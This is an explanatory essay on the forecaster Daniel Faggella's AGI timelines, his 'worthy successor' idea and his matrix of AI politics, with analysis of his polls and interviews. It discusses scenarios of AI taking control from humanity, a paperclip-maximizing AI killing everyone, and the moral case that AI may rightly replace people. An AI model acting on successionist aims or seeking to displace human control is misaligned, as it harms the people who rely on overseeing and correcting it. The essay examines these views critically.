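# Daniel Faggella on when AGI will arrive and how long humanity has left

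## Who Faggella is and what he said about AGI before 2023

Daniel Faggella is an American market researcher and podcaster. He argues that machines as capable as people are close, that humanity in its present form will fade out some time after they arrive, and that the choice left to people is what kind of mind comes next. He founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how companies use AI, and he hosts The Trajectory, a podcast on what might follow humanity. Most of the statements people now associate with him date from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His older essays, talks and polls show whether he already held these views before then.

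Before working in AI, Faggella studied cognitive science and took a master's degree at the University of Pennsylvania in applied positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well. According to the biography on his company's site, Emerj's *Daniel Faggella*, he became convinced at the end of 2012 that the next advances in intelligence and sentience would come from AI and neuroscience. He funded Emerj, at first called TechEmergence, by selling two earlier businesses. An early profile, Robohub's *Daniel Faggella*, credits him with a book on the philosophy of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

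People introducing Faggella often mention that he has interviewed close to a thousand AI leaders and executives, but few of those conversations concerned the far future. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he told the technology journalist John Koetsier that he spends his working week on banks, drug developers and retailers, and that he talked with Goldman Sachs's chief information officer about AI in banking. He said most executives he meets find the idea of a posthuman future crazy or too uncomfortable to think about. The interviews therefore show that he knows the industry well, but not that the industry agrees with him.

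### The terms, and three separate events

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though some speakers set a higher bar than others. Koetsier, for instance, defined it as AI reaching human-level intelligence, with superhuman ability probably following soon after. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some later stage, will arrive. "Posthuman" covers any intelligence beyond the human form, whether an enhanced person, a merger of person and machine, or a machine alone. This broad definition matters because Faggella's early essays deal mostly with enhancement and merger.

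Faggella calls humanity's decline "attenuation", which does not necessarily mean a sudden or violent extinction. On a TechTarget podcast that Sutner describes in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, he explained the term as "we would fade out" and left open whether the fading would be friendly or bad.

Successionism is the moral position that AI should take humanity's place, or may rightly do so. Someone who expects attenuation and dreads it is a pessimist, not a successionist. In *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, Samuel contrasts successionists with humanists, who want AI to serve human flourishing. Faggella is a successionist, with conditions, because he hopes for a "worthy successor", a posthuman mind so capable and valuable that people would gladly hand it the future.

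Faggella's predictions concern three possible developments that listeners often treat as one: AGI arrives, humans lose control of events, and the human form comes to an end. Any of these could happen without the others, at least for a long while. A government might keep an AGI under tight control for decades. People might lose their say over the world and go on living in it, as most wild animals do now. The human form could disappear without AGI if enough people chose implants and upgrades for enough generations. To estimate how long humanity has left from a forecast that AGI is five years away, Faggella also needs claims about what a more capable mind would do and how quickly people would change or die out.

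### The polls of AI researchers

Faggella polled AI researchers through his company at least three times in the 2010s, and he has since mentioned this work as part of his background in the subject. The polls are the closest thing to systematic evidence on timing from his early career, but none of the three asked when AGI would arrive.

The first survey, in 2015, was about consciousness. Over five months, Faggella's team combined interviews and survey answers from 33 researchers, including past guests of his interview series and well-known figures in AGI research. Emerj's *Could Artificial Intelligence Become Conscious?* gives the question as when they believed, with 90% confidence, that AI would be capable of self-aware consciousness. Faggella reports in *Conscious AI*, an editorial he first published in February 2016, that eight of the 33 chose 2036 to 2060. But there he describes the question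 more loosely, as when "we might see" machines that are self-aware in the way animals are. The two wordings could get very different answers, since a researcher who thinks conscious machines might appear by 2040 could easily give 2090 as the date for 90% confidence. Emerj closed the full data to the public in November 2018, so outsiders can no longer check the individual answers to see how respondents understood the question.

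For the second poll, reported in *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks*, Faggella (2016) asked more than 30 researchers, most with doctorates, to name the most likely AI-related risk in the next 20 years and in the next 100. For the 20-year period, 36.36% named automation and the economy, and 18.18% said there were no inherent short-term risks. For the 100-year period, 27.27% named human mismanagement of AI, and 21.21% named automation and economic trouble. These percentages correspond to 12, 6, 9 and 7 people out of 33. Faggella called the 36.36% "the majority", though it was only the largest group.

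The poll roughly shows which risks AI researchers worried about in 2016, but not how worried they were. Respondents named the most likely risk without giving its probability, so the poll would put a researcher who thought mismanagement almost certain in the same category as one who thought it a remote possibility.

Faggella told Koetsier that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, had answered one of the risk polls, and that he had interviewed Bengio eight or nine years earlier. As Faggella remembers it, Bengio thought then that AI risk was not real and not worth considering even on a hundred-year horizon. The timing and the hundred-year question both fit the 2016 poll, but the text of Faggella's write-up contains no individual answers, and the blunt wording is his paraphrase from memory.

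Bengio did change his mind. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he dates the change to ChatGPT, when he realized that progress was much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. Faggella, who later interviewed him again, reports that Bengio had dismissed the danger because the systems he worked on every day seemed too stupid to become dangerous, and because he resisted the thought that his life's work might help bring about the end of humanity. By October 2025 Bengio was publicly warning that AI could cause human extinction within ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. If Faggella's memory is right, one of the best-informed people in his sample held a view that he later considered badly wrong. That is a reason to put little weight on the reassuring answers in the 2016 poll,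 and not much more on the alarming ones, since working close to the technology did not make Bengio good at forecasting it.

The third poll comes closest to a timeline. For *When Will We Reach the Singularity?*, Emerj asked 32 researchers with doctorates when they expected the singularity, which it defined as a hypothetical event in which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence, with profound consequences for society. *When will singularity happen?* (AIMultiple, 2024) dates the poll to 2019. Of those who answered, 45% expected the event before 2060, 34% expected it after 2060, and 21% thought it would probably never happen. In all, 62% expected it before 2100 and 17% expected it later.

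These figures fit 29 respondents, not 32, so three people probably skipped the question. On that count, seven people chose the most popular range, 2036 to 2060, and six chose "likely never", which came second. Emerj did not draw its respondents at random, and even in a random sample of this size, the 45% figure would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points in either direction. Emerj conceded that people who take the singularity seriously may be more likely to answer a poll about it, and quoted the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had dismissed an earlier questionnaire of this kind as biased and a waste of time. In a companion article, *How We Will Reach the Singularity*, the firm added that "almost all" of the 32 worked in AI.

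Emerj compared its results with larger surveys but misread a forecast in one of them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked some 550 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a definition close to AGI. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Emerj took the second figure to mean that half the respondents saw a 90% chance of AGI arriving only after 2075, the reverse of what it meant, and concluded that its own panel expected the singularity decades sooner. The numbers do not support that conclusion. If "never" counts as the latest possible answer, the median answer in Emerj's poll falls between 2060 and 2100. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of matching them. The two groups' expectations look roughly alike, as far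 as anyone can compare answers to such different questions.

Later surveys were much larger than Faggella's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gathered predictions from 2,778 published researchers in October 2023 and checked whether willingness to take part had skewed the results. Faggella's polls are useful mainly as a record of what he was hearing at the time, and they were not what later persuaded him that AGI was near. Only about a fifth of the 2019 respondents expected the singularity before 2036, and more than half put it after 2060 or ruled it out.

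### What he wrote before ChatGPT

Faggella's earliest dated essays already discuss moving beyond the human form. In May 2013, in *Why Augmentation Isn't So "Far Out"*, he argued that people adopt whatever helps them get what they want, from the spear to the smartphone, and would adopt memory implants and artificial senses for the same reason. He expected doctors to use such devices first to treat the sick and disabled, and healthy people to want them later. Enhancement, he believed, "will be inevitable". He wrote that these steps would take people well beyond the plateau they had been on for 50,000 years, and noted that some experts thought it ridiculous to imagine *Homo sapiens* piloting spacecraft in the year 3000. He gave no date for AGI. The essay mentions machines with human-level consciousness as one possibility among several, alongside virtual worlds and expanded senses.

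Three months later he was more cautious about whether people *should* pursue this. In *Would Technological "Enhancement" Make Us More, or Less, Human?* (2013), Faggella found Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the price-performance of information technology doubles about every year, "rather convincing" despite its possible failings. But he expected people to keep disagreeing about whether to surpass biology, and asked only that they not reject the idea dogmatically.

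His TEDx talk on the same theme, *Tinkering with consciousness*, went online in December 2014. According to its published description, humanity is on the verge of a "leap" into a future where people can reshape and expand consciousness. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank with Faggella on its advisory board, posted the talk in June 2015. In the accompanying biography, his stated purpose was to start a global conversation about enhancing minds "beyond what is today recognized as 'human'", and he called himself neither an optimist nor a pessimist.

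*Conscious AI* focuses on machines that might replace people rather than improve them. Faggella argued that if consciousness is what ultimately matters morally, and if people may be able to create it in machines and expand it enormously, then creating it is the gravest ethical act conceivable. He urged readers to think about how they design what will "potentially come after us, and potentially supersede us". He wrote that the question had consumed him since the end of 2012, a date his official biography also gives, and that it had led him to found the company. Since ethics was not a business but advising executives was, he planned to grow the firm through market research first and later use its standing to inform the policy debate. Faggella revised the piece in March 2017, and someone has since changed the company's name in it from TechEmergence to Emerj, so the current text may differ from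 the 2016 version.

That editorial also best shows how little urgency he expressed at the time. He wrote that he was "not one to prognosticate". He thought the question would deserve attention even if only our grandchildren had to face it, or if conscious machines were hundreds of years off, and that time might be on humanity's side, "at least to some degree". He also sounded calmer about control than he does now. He opened the 2016 risk survey by calling technology "a tool largely under human control", though he added that the line between control and chaos can blur once a technology spreads. On the TechTarget podcast, by contrast, he doubted that people would have much control over how they fade out.

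There are few dated records of Faggella's views between 2017 and the release of ChatGPT. The 2019 poll shows that he was still thinking about the subject. One article in the series, Emerj's *After the Singularity, Will Humans Matter?*, discusses whether people would still have a role once machines surpassed them. But the poll put that question to other people, so it doesn't establish his own view or when he began to think the answer was no.

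About a decade before ChatGPT, Faggella already believed that humanity would give way to something beyond it. Unlike Bengio, he did not pick up this belief from the excitement of 2023. In the early record, he gives no date for AGI and does not claim that humanity would fade out soon after it arrived. In 2013 he mostly imagined people becoming posthuman themselves, at a pace they could still guide. At some point after March 2017 he came to expect that machines would get there first and that people would have little say in what followed. His surviving statements do not show whether ChatGPT caused that change or only gave him an audience for it.

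## The interviews: how soon AGI comes and what then happens to humans

In his interviews, Faggella comes closest to giving a date in a parting remark on *TechFirst with John Koetsier*. After half an hour on what might follow AGI, Koetsier said he looked forward to seeing how it all develops "over the next 5, 10, 20, 30 years". Faggella replied that they would find out one way or another, and added, "We may only have two or three, so fingers crossed." The episode is dated April 12, 2024, so the two or three years end between April 2026 and April 2027.

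Faggella did not say what would happen in that time or how likely it was. He might have meant that AGI would arrive, that people would lose control of events, or only that the answer would be clear sooner than Koetsier thought. The last reading fits best with the sentence before it. His other remarks in the conversation also suggest that he did not expect the end by 2027. He wanted countries to coordinate for a while before anyone tried to build a successor to humanity, and he thought brain implants might be part of the route to AGI. Either would probably take longer than two or three years.

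Another guest on the show, SingularityNET chief executive Ben Goertzel, gave a more exact forecast. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he spoke to Koetsier shortly before the Panama conference at which Faggella also gave a talk. Goertzel put AGI three to eight years away, which from early 2024 means between early 2027 and early 2032. People may still argue over whether a particular system counts as AGI.

Faggella's later appearances don't narrow his own estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024) came out three weeks after the TechFirst episode. The institute's list of topics includes whether humanity should eventually create AGI and what limits AI progress, but not when AGI might come. Sutner gives no date for the TechTarget podcast, but it is probably from the same year, since Faggella discussed election deepfakes on it. Sutner summarizes Faggella's view as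 AGI arriving sooner than many people think, but doesn't say how much sooner.

In June 2025 Faggella began a podcast series on the early effects of AGI on work and private life. The directory podm8 dates the first episode to June 6. In the episode *What are Humans Even Good For in Five Years?*, Faggella interviewed David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto professor and former Anthropic researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence gradually, without a sudden takeover. It would be a mistake to read the title as Faggella's forecast for June 2030, five years after the episode, because it is a question and podcast hosts choose titles partly to attract listeners.

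The writer Robert Wright recorded a conversation with Daniel Faggella on January 7, 2026. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026) covers which succession scenarios to avoid and whether AI would have any use for people. Wright reserved the segments on the current pace of AI progress and on "Dan's cosmic p(doom)" for paying subscribers. P(doom) is slang for the probability someone gives to AI ending in disaster, so if Faggella gave a figure in that segment, it would not be a date for AGI.

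None of these statements gives a year for AGI or a probability that it will arrive by then, and nobody can score a forecast without both. Under the Brier score, a common scoring rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 would get a penalty of 0.09 if AGI arrived by then and 0.49 if it didn't. Faggella's timeline is a rough expectation that AGI is near, and "two or three" can't be scored this way.

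The heads of the leading AI companies have been only somewhat more precise. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that "powerful capabilities" were close, "in the next 2–3 years". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as ten years away, but by January 2025 he had cut that to three to five years. If Faggella's April 2024 remark did refer to AGI, he was describing a shorter wait than Hassabis did half a year later.

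### What he expects once AGI exists

Faggella said on the TechTarget podcast that "should we have AGI", it would most likely not be "too long from there" before humanity faded out. The claim is conditional, so someone could accept it and still think AGI is a century away. It is also unclear how long "too long" is. Faggella often compares humanity with fish and single-celled life, and on that scale two hundred years is very short.

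His reasoning is clearer on TechFirst. He told Koetsier that people do not let goldfinches or woodlice set criminal law or decide where the sewers go, because it would be very hard to run a society that way. A mind as far above people as people are above woodlice would have equally good reasons not to consult people. This is a decent argument that humans would lose their say, but a much weaker one that they would gradually disappear, since goldfinches and woodlice survive without a say in how society is run. To show that humans would disappear, Faggella needs a further reason, such as machines taking the land and energy that people live on.

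The closest thing to such a reason in the interview is a prediction that doesn't involve AGI. Faggella expects people to spend most of their time in experiences that AI generates for each of them, based on their past preferences and their bodies' responses, and delivers through virtual reality and touch. For example, he wanted his Boston office window to show a purple sky and a dragon. He thought such experiences would serve every human drive, could replace romantic relationships, and needed almost no new technology, except perhaps better headsets. He didn't say that people would have fewer children as a result, but that seems plausible. If they did, humanity could shrink over several generations while still nominally in charge.

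Other people have tried to model the separate question of how quickly AGI would lead to something far beyond it. The forecasting group AI Futures estimates the time between AI that can automate coding at a leading AI company and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With one forecaster's settings, the gap is one year. It grows to 1.75 years with a colleague's value for just one setting, how quickly AI systems improve at "research taste", roughly the knack of choosing which experiments are worth running. If the model is about right, estimates like these support the idea that machines could move well past people soon after AGI. They don't cover what would happen to people afterwards, which is what most of Faggella's conditional claim is about.

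### Whether humanity must fade out anyway

Faggella also believes that humanity will fade out whatever happens with AGI in the next few years. He told Koetsier he suspected that we must "attenuate", because "everything before us has", and hoped it could be pleasant. Elsewhere in the interview he said that most executives do not see the "inevitability" of what he believes is coming.

As a claim about evolutionary time, this is reasonable. Most species that have ever lived are extinct, and it would be odd if *Homo sapiens* still existed in its present form in a hundred million years. But "everything" is too strong. Faggella likes to trace a line from wriggling amino acids through eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) and fish with legs to people, and single-celled eukaryotes and fish are both still around. New forms of life have often joined the old ones without replacing them. Some old forms disappeared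 by slowly turning into their descendants, which is a much gentler fate than dying out and closer to what Faggella imagined in 2013 for people.

More importantly, the pattern is no reason to expect extinction within decades. Paleontologists commonly estimate that a mammal species lasts about a million years. On that evidence alone, the chance that a given species ends within a particular thirty-year period is about 0.003%. The calculation is crude, and humans are an unusual mammal, but it shows how little urgency the history of life justifies. Anyone who thinks humanity has only decades left must be relying on AI or some other new danger, and then the argument rests entirely on the claims about AGI.

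The outcome is also hard to call inevitable because people, unlike any earlier species, might see their successor coming and decide against it. Faggella acknowledges that some people want a permanent ban on anything beyond humanity, whether brain implants or strong AI. He told Koetsier that it would be very hard to stop those "snowballs from rolling" without strict national and international control, and that such control risks turning authoritarian. Koetsier went further and thought the technology was already beyond anyone's control. They may both be right, but this is a judgment about politics. The example of fish with legs is not evidence for it, and a few determined governments could prove it wrong.

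### The ending he hopes for

Many people who expect superhuman AI hope to merge with it. Faggella calls this a "sparkling and lovely vision" but doubts that it would work. He uses Spinoza's term potentia for the whole range of powers by which a being acts and persists. He would like to be part of its spread through the universe, but he doesn't see what his mind could add to planet-sized computers a billion times faster and more creative than he is. He suspects that people believe in merging because they need to get up in the morning, and calls it a "childlike belief" in one's own specialness.

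He did allow that people might merge with machines along the way. He thought implants might help engineers better understand how neurons work, reach AGI, and perhaps ensure that it is conscious. He imagined himself "jacked in", with his data feeding the larger system like everyone else's. He thought people would have few ways to stay relevant once that system existed.

This argument works well against someone who plans to attach a human mind to a vastly larger machine and expects the human part to matter. It is weaker against someone who keeps upgrading every part of the mind. That person might keep up, but so little of the original mind would remain that Faggella could fairly count this as another way for humanity to fade out.

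He hopes instead for charity. People would upload their individual minds into a "sugar cube" of quantum computing hardware and live through a trillion years of simulated bliss. His examples were writing Shakespeare's best sonnet, falling in love and eating ice cream, each multiplied a thousandfold in directions that people have no words for. Perhaps six hours would pass outside. Then the great intelligence would find a more productive use for the hardware, and the simulated lives would end.

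Faggella picked the numbers loosely, but they explain why he thinks the request might be granted. Fitting a trillion years into six hours means running the simulation about 1.5 quadrillion times faster than ordinary life, or about 46 million years for every second outside. At that rate, the machine could give humanity an almost endless retirement using a little hardware for an afternoon. It is unclear whether any physical computer could run a mind that fast.

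The hope also depends on the machine being kind, and on an uploaded mind being conscious and being the same person, rather than a copy that enjoys itself after the original has died. Faggella calls this only the best that people could hope for, so he isn't predicting it. Still, his explanation of why others believe in merging applies here too, because a trillion years of bliss is at least as comforting a thought as having a small part to play among the machines.

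Koetsier was not persuaded that people would need to bow out. He cited Poul Anderson's novel *The Boat of a Million Years*, in which a handful of people who never age find that the world has left them behind and set off by spaceship for the center of the galaxy. He would like to do something similar and spend his time exploring. Faggella, who reads very little fiction, didn't know the book. But the objection is a good one, because a person can be irrelevant to how the world is run, as most people already are, and still have plenty of reasons to go on living.

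### The lake house

Faggella told Koetsier that most of the executives he meets expect life to carry on much as it does now, including people with doctorates who have watched AI advance for years. He said they expect that in 20 years their children will be taking their own children to the family's lake house, with better phones and cars that drive themselves.

He said some of them may regard the posthuman future as science fiction because the world has not changed that much in their lifetimes. Others may find it too painful to think about, because doing so makes it harder to "kiss them damn kids on the forehead" at night. He thought ChatGPT had shaken people a little, but that it would take something bigger before most of them faced the risks.

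Both explanations are plausible, but the executives could still be right, since people can hold a true belief because it is comfortable. The same reasoning could apply to Faggella, who has spent years writing and speaking about the end of the human era and would find it awkward if nothing much happened. The executives may also have better reasons than he credits them with. In the same interview, Faggella called change in large companies a "very slow grinding process" and said that the world had not seen even 2% of what existing AI could do to an industry such as insurance. People who watch that process every day might reasonably expect less dramatic change over the next 20 years than they would from the technology alone.

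### How the remark looks in late 2026

The two-year mark from the TechFirst episode passed in April 2026. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman later said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived.

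The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra had impressive results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the benchmark's makers warn against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. Bauschard, who writes about education, called Astra "proto-AGI" because it had not shown robust human-level ability across the full range of real life.

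*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) did define AGI, as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. In November, Mollick judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. Given a single request, Fable worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a game console. It also built a website recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, a job Mollick thought would have taken people months. However, the first version of the site was accurate but joyless, the second was childish, and Fable identified neither problem until he complained.

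If Faggella meant AGI in this fairly modest sense, "two or three" was a good guess, and better than it sounded in 2024. If he meant that people had two or three years before losing control of their future, that period ends in April 2027, and as of early December 2026 people still run the governments and the AI companies. The events of 2026 provide little evidence for or against humanity fading out.

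The guess looks worse if AGI has to cover whole jobs. Mollick's definition deliberately leaves out dealing with other people and the physical world, so it excludes most real occupations, where computer work is only one part of the job. He also asked Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Its plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the company. He concluded that if AGI means running a business consistently and independently, "we are likely not there yet".

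Other tests of this kind have put AI in charge of real businesses. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes a café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It treats the gap between tidy and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

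## The worthy successor essay: from limited time to the choice of a successor

Faggella expects people to soon lose their say over the future to something else. In his essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*, he describes what that successor should be like. He had probably published it by spring 2024, since he used the phrase when he spoke to Koetsier that April. Soon after the Panama conference, in *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*, the podcasters Wood and Chace discussed with him how to judge whether a superintelligent AI is a worthy successor, and they linked to the essay in their notes.

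In the passage that Sutner quotes, Faggella defines a worthy successor as a being that surpasses the whole of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, "subsequently", moral value. By 2025, according to a Wired report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, he was also describing it as a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, set life's future course. He said that building such a mind should be the "moral aim" of advanced AI.

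These descriptions could fit different machines. A mind worth more than all of humanity might still frighten everyone who met it, and a charming machine of little worth might persuade people to hand over the future gladly. Both descriptions concern who decides where life goes next, and neither requires humans to die out. People could in principle live on under a successor that treated them well.

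The word "subsequently" in the essay's definition suggests that moral value follows from capability. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes one way a being could matter more than people, which is to have much more of something that already counts morally. For classical utilitarians, that is the capacity for pleasure and pain. A machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might then deserve priority over people, as people do over frogs. But on this account, a machine that was only better at physics and harder to destroy would gain no moral standing from those advantages.

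Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) includes a pessimistic story about an extreme case, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. The AI isn't conscious, makes no art, and studies science only to build better paperclip machinery. It would easily beat humanity on capability, intelligence and ability to survive, so it would be a worthy successor if moral value simply followed from those three. Faggella plainly doesn't want that, so he needs a further condition. The most likely one is consciousness, which he had treated in 2016 as possibly the thing that ultimately matters morally. He also told Koetsier that people experience far more "richness in life" than an amino acid does, and that there is presumably as much room above people as below them.

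### What potentia adds

Faggella wants a successor to spread potentia through the universe. The seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza held that each thing strives to persist in its own being, and he identified virtue with the power to do so. Faggella applies this idea to the whole history of life. A bacterium can swim toward food, a fish can see and flee, and a person can also write a sonnet or prove a theorem. A successor would add powers that people cannot imagine. On the TechTarget podcast, he described an intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions, calling this "keeping the torch of life alive". This helps explain why his definition includes survival, since a brilliant mind that soon perished would end the process.

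Potentia covers many powers at once, so maximizing it has no obvious absurd result, unlike maximizing a narrower idea of what ultimately matters, such as complexity. By one standard mathematical measure, a text's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can produce it, which makes a string of random letters more complex than a Shakespeare sonnet of the same length. A machine that maximized complexity in this sense would fill the universe with noise.

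But potentia escapes the problem partly because nobody can measure it. The concept gives no way to rank a mind that feels a great deal against one that can do a great deal, and the paperclip maker is troubling because it has enormous powers and no inner life. Spinoza's philosophy is also awkward support for Faggella's view, because if every being strives to persist as what it is, people have at least as much reason to defend their own future as to hand it to something with more potentia.

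### The argument in five steps

Faggella does not number his premises, but his interviews and the essay's definition fit together as follows:

1. Humans will not steer the future for long. This is a forecast.
2. What comes after them could be enormously valuable or nearly worthless. This is mainly a moral claim, because it assumes that posthuman lives can have value of their own.
3. A good successor will not appear automatically. This is a forecast, although deciding what counts as "good" is a moral matter.
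4. People can still affect which successor appears. This is a forecast too.
5. The successor's character is therefore the urgent question. This is a moral conclusion about where people should put their effort.

The forecast in step 1 sets the deadline. In 2016, Faggella thought the creation of conscious machines deserved attention even if it was hundreds of years away, so on his view a short timeline makes the question more urgent but not more important. A reader who rejects his timeline could still accept steps 2 and 3 and think there is plenty of time to work on them.

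What he told Koetsier supports step 3 more than the other steps. He did not believe that engineers could take "the first thing that smells like strong AI", run it on an enormous number of chips and get something that spreads value through the galaxy. This is a sensible default assumption, because a powerful machine could effectively pursue many possible goals, and most of them have nothing to do with making the universe better. It is possible that any mind clever enough to outcompete people would also be conscious and curious, but Alexander treats that as the lucky case and doesn't count on it.

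Faggella defends step 4 the least, though his conclusion depends on it. In the notes to *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he lists "What should we do about it?" as one of the three main questions he asks his guests, which presupposes that people can do something. His argument also requires that people already know enough to do more good than harm. If researchers today tried to make AI conscious because they thought a worthy successor should be, but misunderstood how consciousness works, they might produce a machine that suffers, or one that only seems to have experiences.

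### If people can't change the outcome

Whether the choice of a successor is urgent depends on when AGI arrives and on the character of what follows. People may or may not be able to change these.

If people can change neither the date nor the successor, Faggella's question may be interesting but isn't urgent, because no answer would affect either one. People could still decide how to spend their remaining time. If they can move the date but not shape the successor, delay would give living people and perhaps their children more years of human life. That would be a good reason to slow down, but not to argue about what a worthy successor is like.

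Faggella's case for urgency is strongest if people can shape the successor but not change when it arrives. They would then have a fixed number of years to influence something that might last for billions, and every year spent on other things would be lost. If they can also change when it arrives, the successor's character matters just as much, but they can slow AI down while they work out what they want and how to build it.

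Faggella said on the TechTarget podcast, "I don't think we'll have much control", which seems to put him among people who think the outcome can't be changed. He had just asked whether humanity's fading out would be friendly or bad, and that surely depends on the character of its successor. If people have little control over that character, they can't do much to choose a worthy successor, which is what he wants them to do.

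The most charitable reading is that people have some influence before a successor exists and little or none afterwards. Until a mind far beyond their own is running, people decide what to build, how to train it and when to switch it on. Faggella said in the same remark that people could perhaps "try to make sure" they had a nice way of bowing out, which makes sense only if they still have some influence. "Not much" control is still some control, and if the stakes are as large as he believes, even a small influence could be worth using.

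This reading makes his position consistent, but it doesn't show that the influence exists. A small push helps only if it goes in the right direction, and people who expect to have little control should worry that commercial and military pressure will outweigh their efforts. Faggella could answer that he wants countries to reduce this pressure.

### His matrix, and why he doesn't want maximum speed

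Faggella presented his Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix in Panama as an alternative to sorting everyone into accelerationists and doomers. Its columns show where someone hopes intelligence will go. Supporters of *preservation* want to ban anything close to surpassing humanity, much as countries ban human cloning. Supporters of *progression* accept brain implants and even strong AI, mostly as tools, so long as human identity and values stay at the center. Supporters of *ascension* hope that future minds will go as far beyond people as people are beyond fish.

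The rows show how to get there. *Controlled* means strict national and international rules. *Collaborative* means treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, which Faggella called "a bit like we have today". *Open* means no regulation, with everything open source. Faggella told Koetsier where he would put himself and two well-known researchers, and Koetsier suggested the bottom-right box for accelerationists.

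| | 1. Preservation | 2. Progression | 3. Ascension |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled** | Roman Yampolskiy, close to A2 | | |
| **B. Collaborative** | | Yoshua Bengio | Faggella |
| **C. Open** | | | Accelerationists |

Faggella placed himself in B3 "currently" but said the labels weren't permanent. He thought it might make sense to stay in B2 "for a little while", and later in the conversation he said he wasn't trying to rush to B3 "tomorrow". Three weeks after that episode came out, the Future of Life Institute published its podcast with him, which included about 15 minutes on whether humanity should "eventually" create AGI. His comments to Koetsier amount to yes, eventually, but not as the prize in an arms race. He called the flowering of minds beyond humanity "the great moral good" and said getting there would take coordination and forethought.

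Faggella thinks humanity's replacement is inevitable, but he wants to slow it down. The effective accelerationists, an online movement that favors the fastest possible technological progress, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar belief. Alexander reports that their website treats such progress as inevitable, professes "faith in the adaptation process" and disclaims any affinity for biological humans. Faggella doesn't share their trust that the process will produce something good. If some successor is inevitable but a good one isn't, rushing mainly raises the risk of getting a bad one.

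Anyone who cares mostly about the posthuman future should be very willing to wait. Suppose a good successor would flourish for a billion years, producing value at a steady rate. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of the total. If those ten years raised the chance of a good successor by one percentage point, the gain would be about a million times the loss. This calculation leaves out the risk that a war or another disaster ends everything during the wait, or that a careless builder creates a successor first.

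By the same reasoning, even a thousand-year delay would be worth it for one extra percentage point, so "a little while" is surprisingly short. Faggella presumably doesn't ask for longer because he worries about authoritarian control. Still, he gave Koetsier no test for when the world would be ready to move from B2 to B3. Without one, a government in a hurry could declare the waiting period over.

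It is also unclear whether collaboration of the kind "we have today" would be strong enough, since today's treaties and international bodies have not stopped companies from racing. Faggella has since written an essay on governance, *Potentia and Potestas: Achieving The Goldilocks Zone of AGI Governance*, which he cites in the notes to an episode of The Trajectory. The title pairs *potentia*, a being's own power to act, with *potestas*, a Latin word for authority over others, and "Goldilocks Zone" implies that there can be too much governance as well as too little. On the TechTarget podcast, he similarly wanted the "right amount" of AI regulation, according to Sutner's summary.

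Wood and Chace's notes also describe Faggella's idea of a "political singularity", the point at which the public realizes that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so, under what conditions. Until then, the choice of a successor belongs in practice to a few companies and governments. If the public did take up the question, many people would probably choose preservation, so wider participation might well make the future he hopes for less likely.

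### Whose future counts

Of Faggella's critics, Bengio has the most similar views. As Faggella describes his position, Bengio is open to an eventual ascension because he sees humans as part of nature, but he wants it to come much more gradually, with a core of human values and real sympathy for the people and other life that exist today. Bengio favors openness in technology by inclination, but he moved toward coordination because he thought open-sourcing such powerful systems could go very badly. Like Faggella, he thinks the first thing to emerge from an AI race may not be any good.

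For now, Faggella and Bengio could support nearly all the same policies. They would disagree once someone had a plausible successor ready and had to weigh its potential against the interests of living people. By his arithmetic, Faggella would favor the successor as soon as further delay stopped improving the odds, while Bengio's concern for people already alive would still be a reason to hold back.

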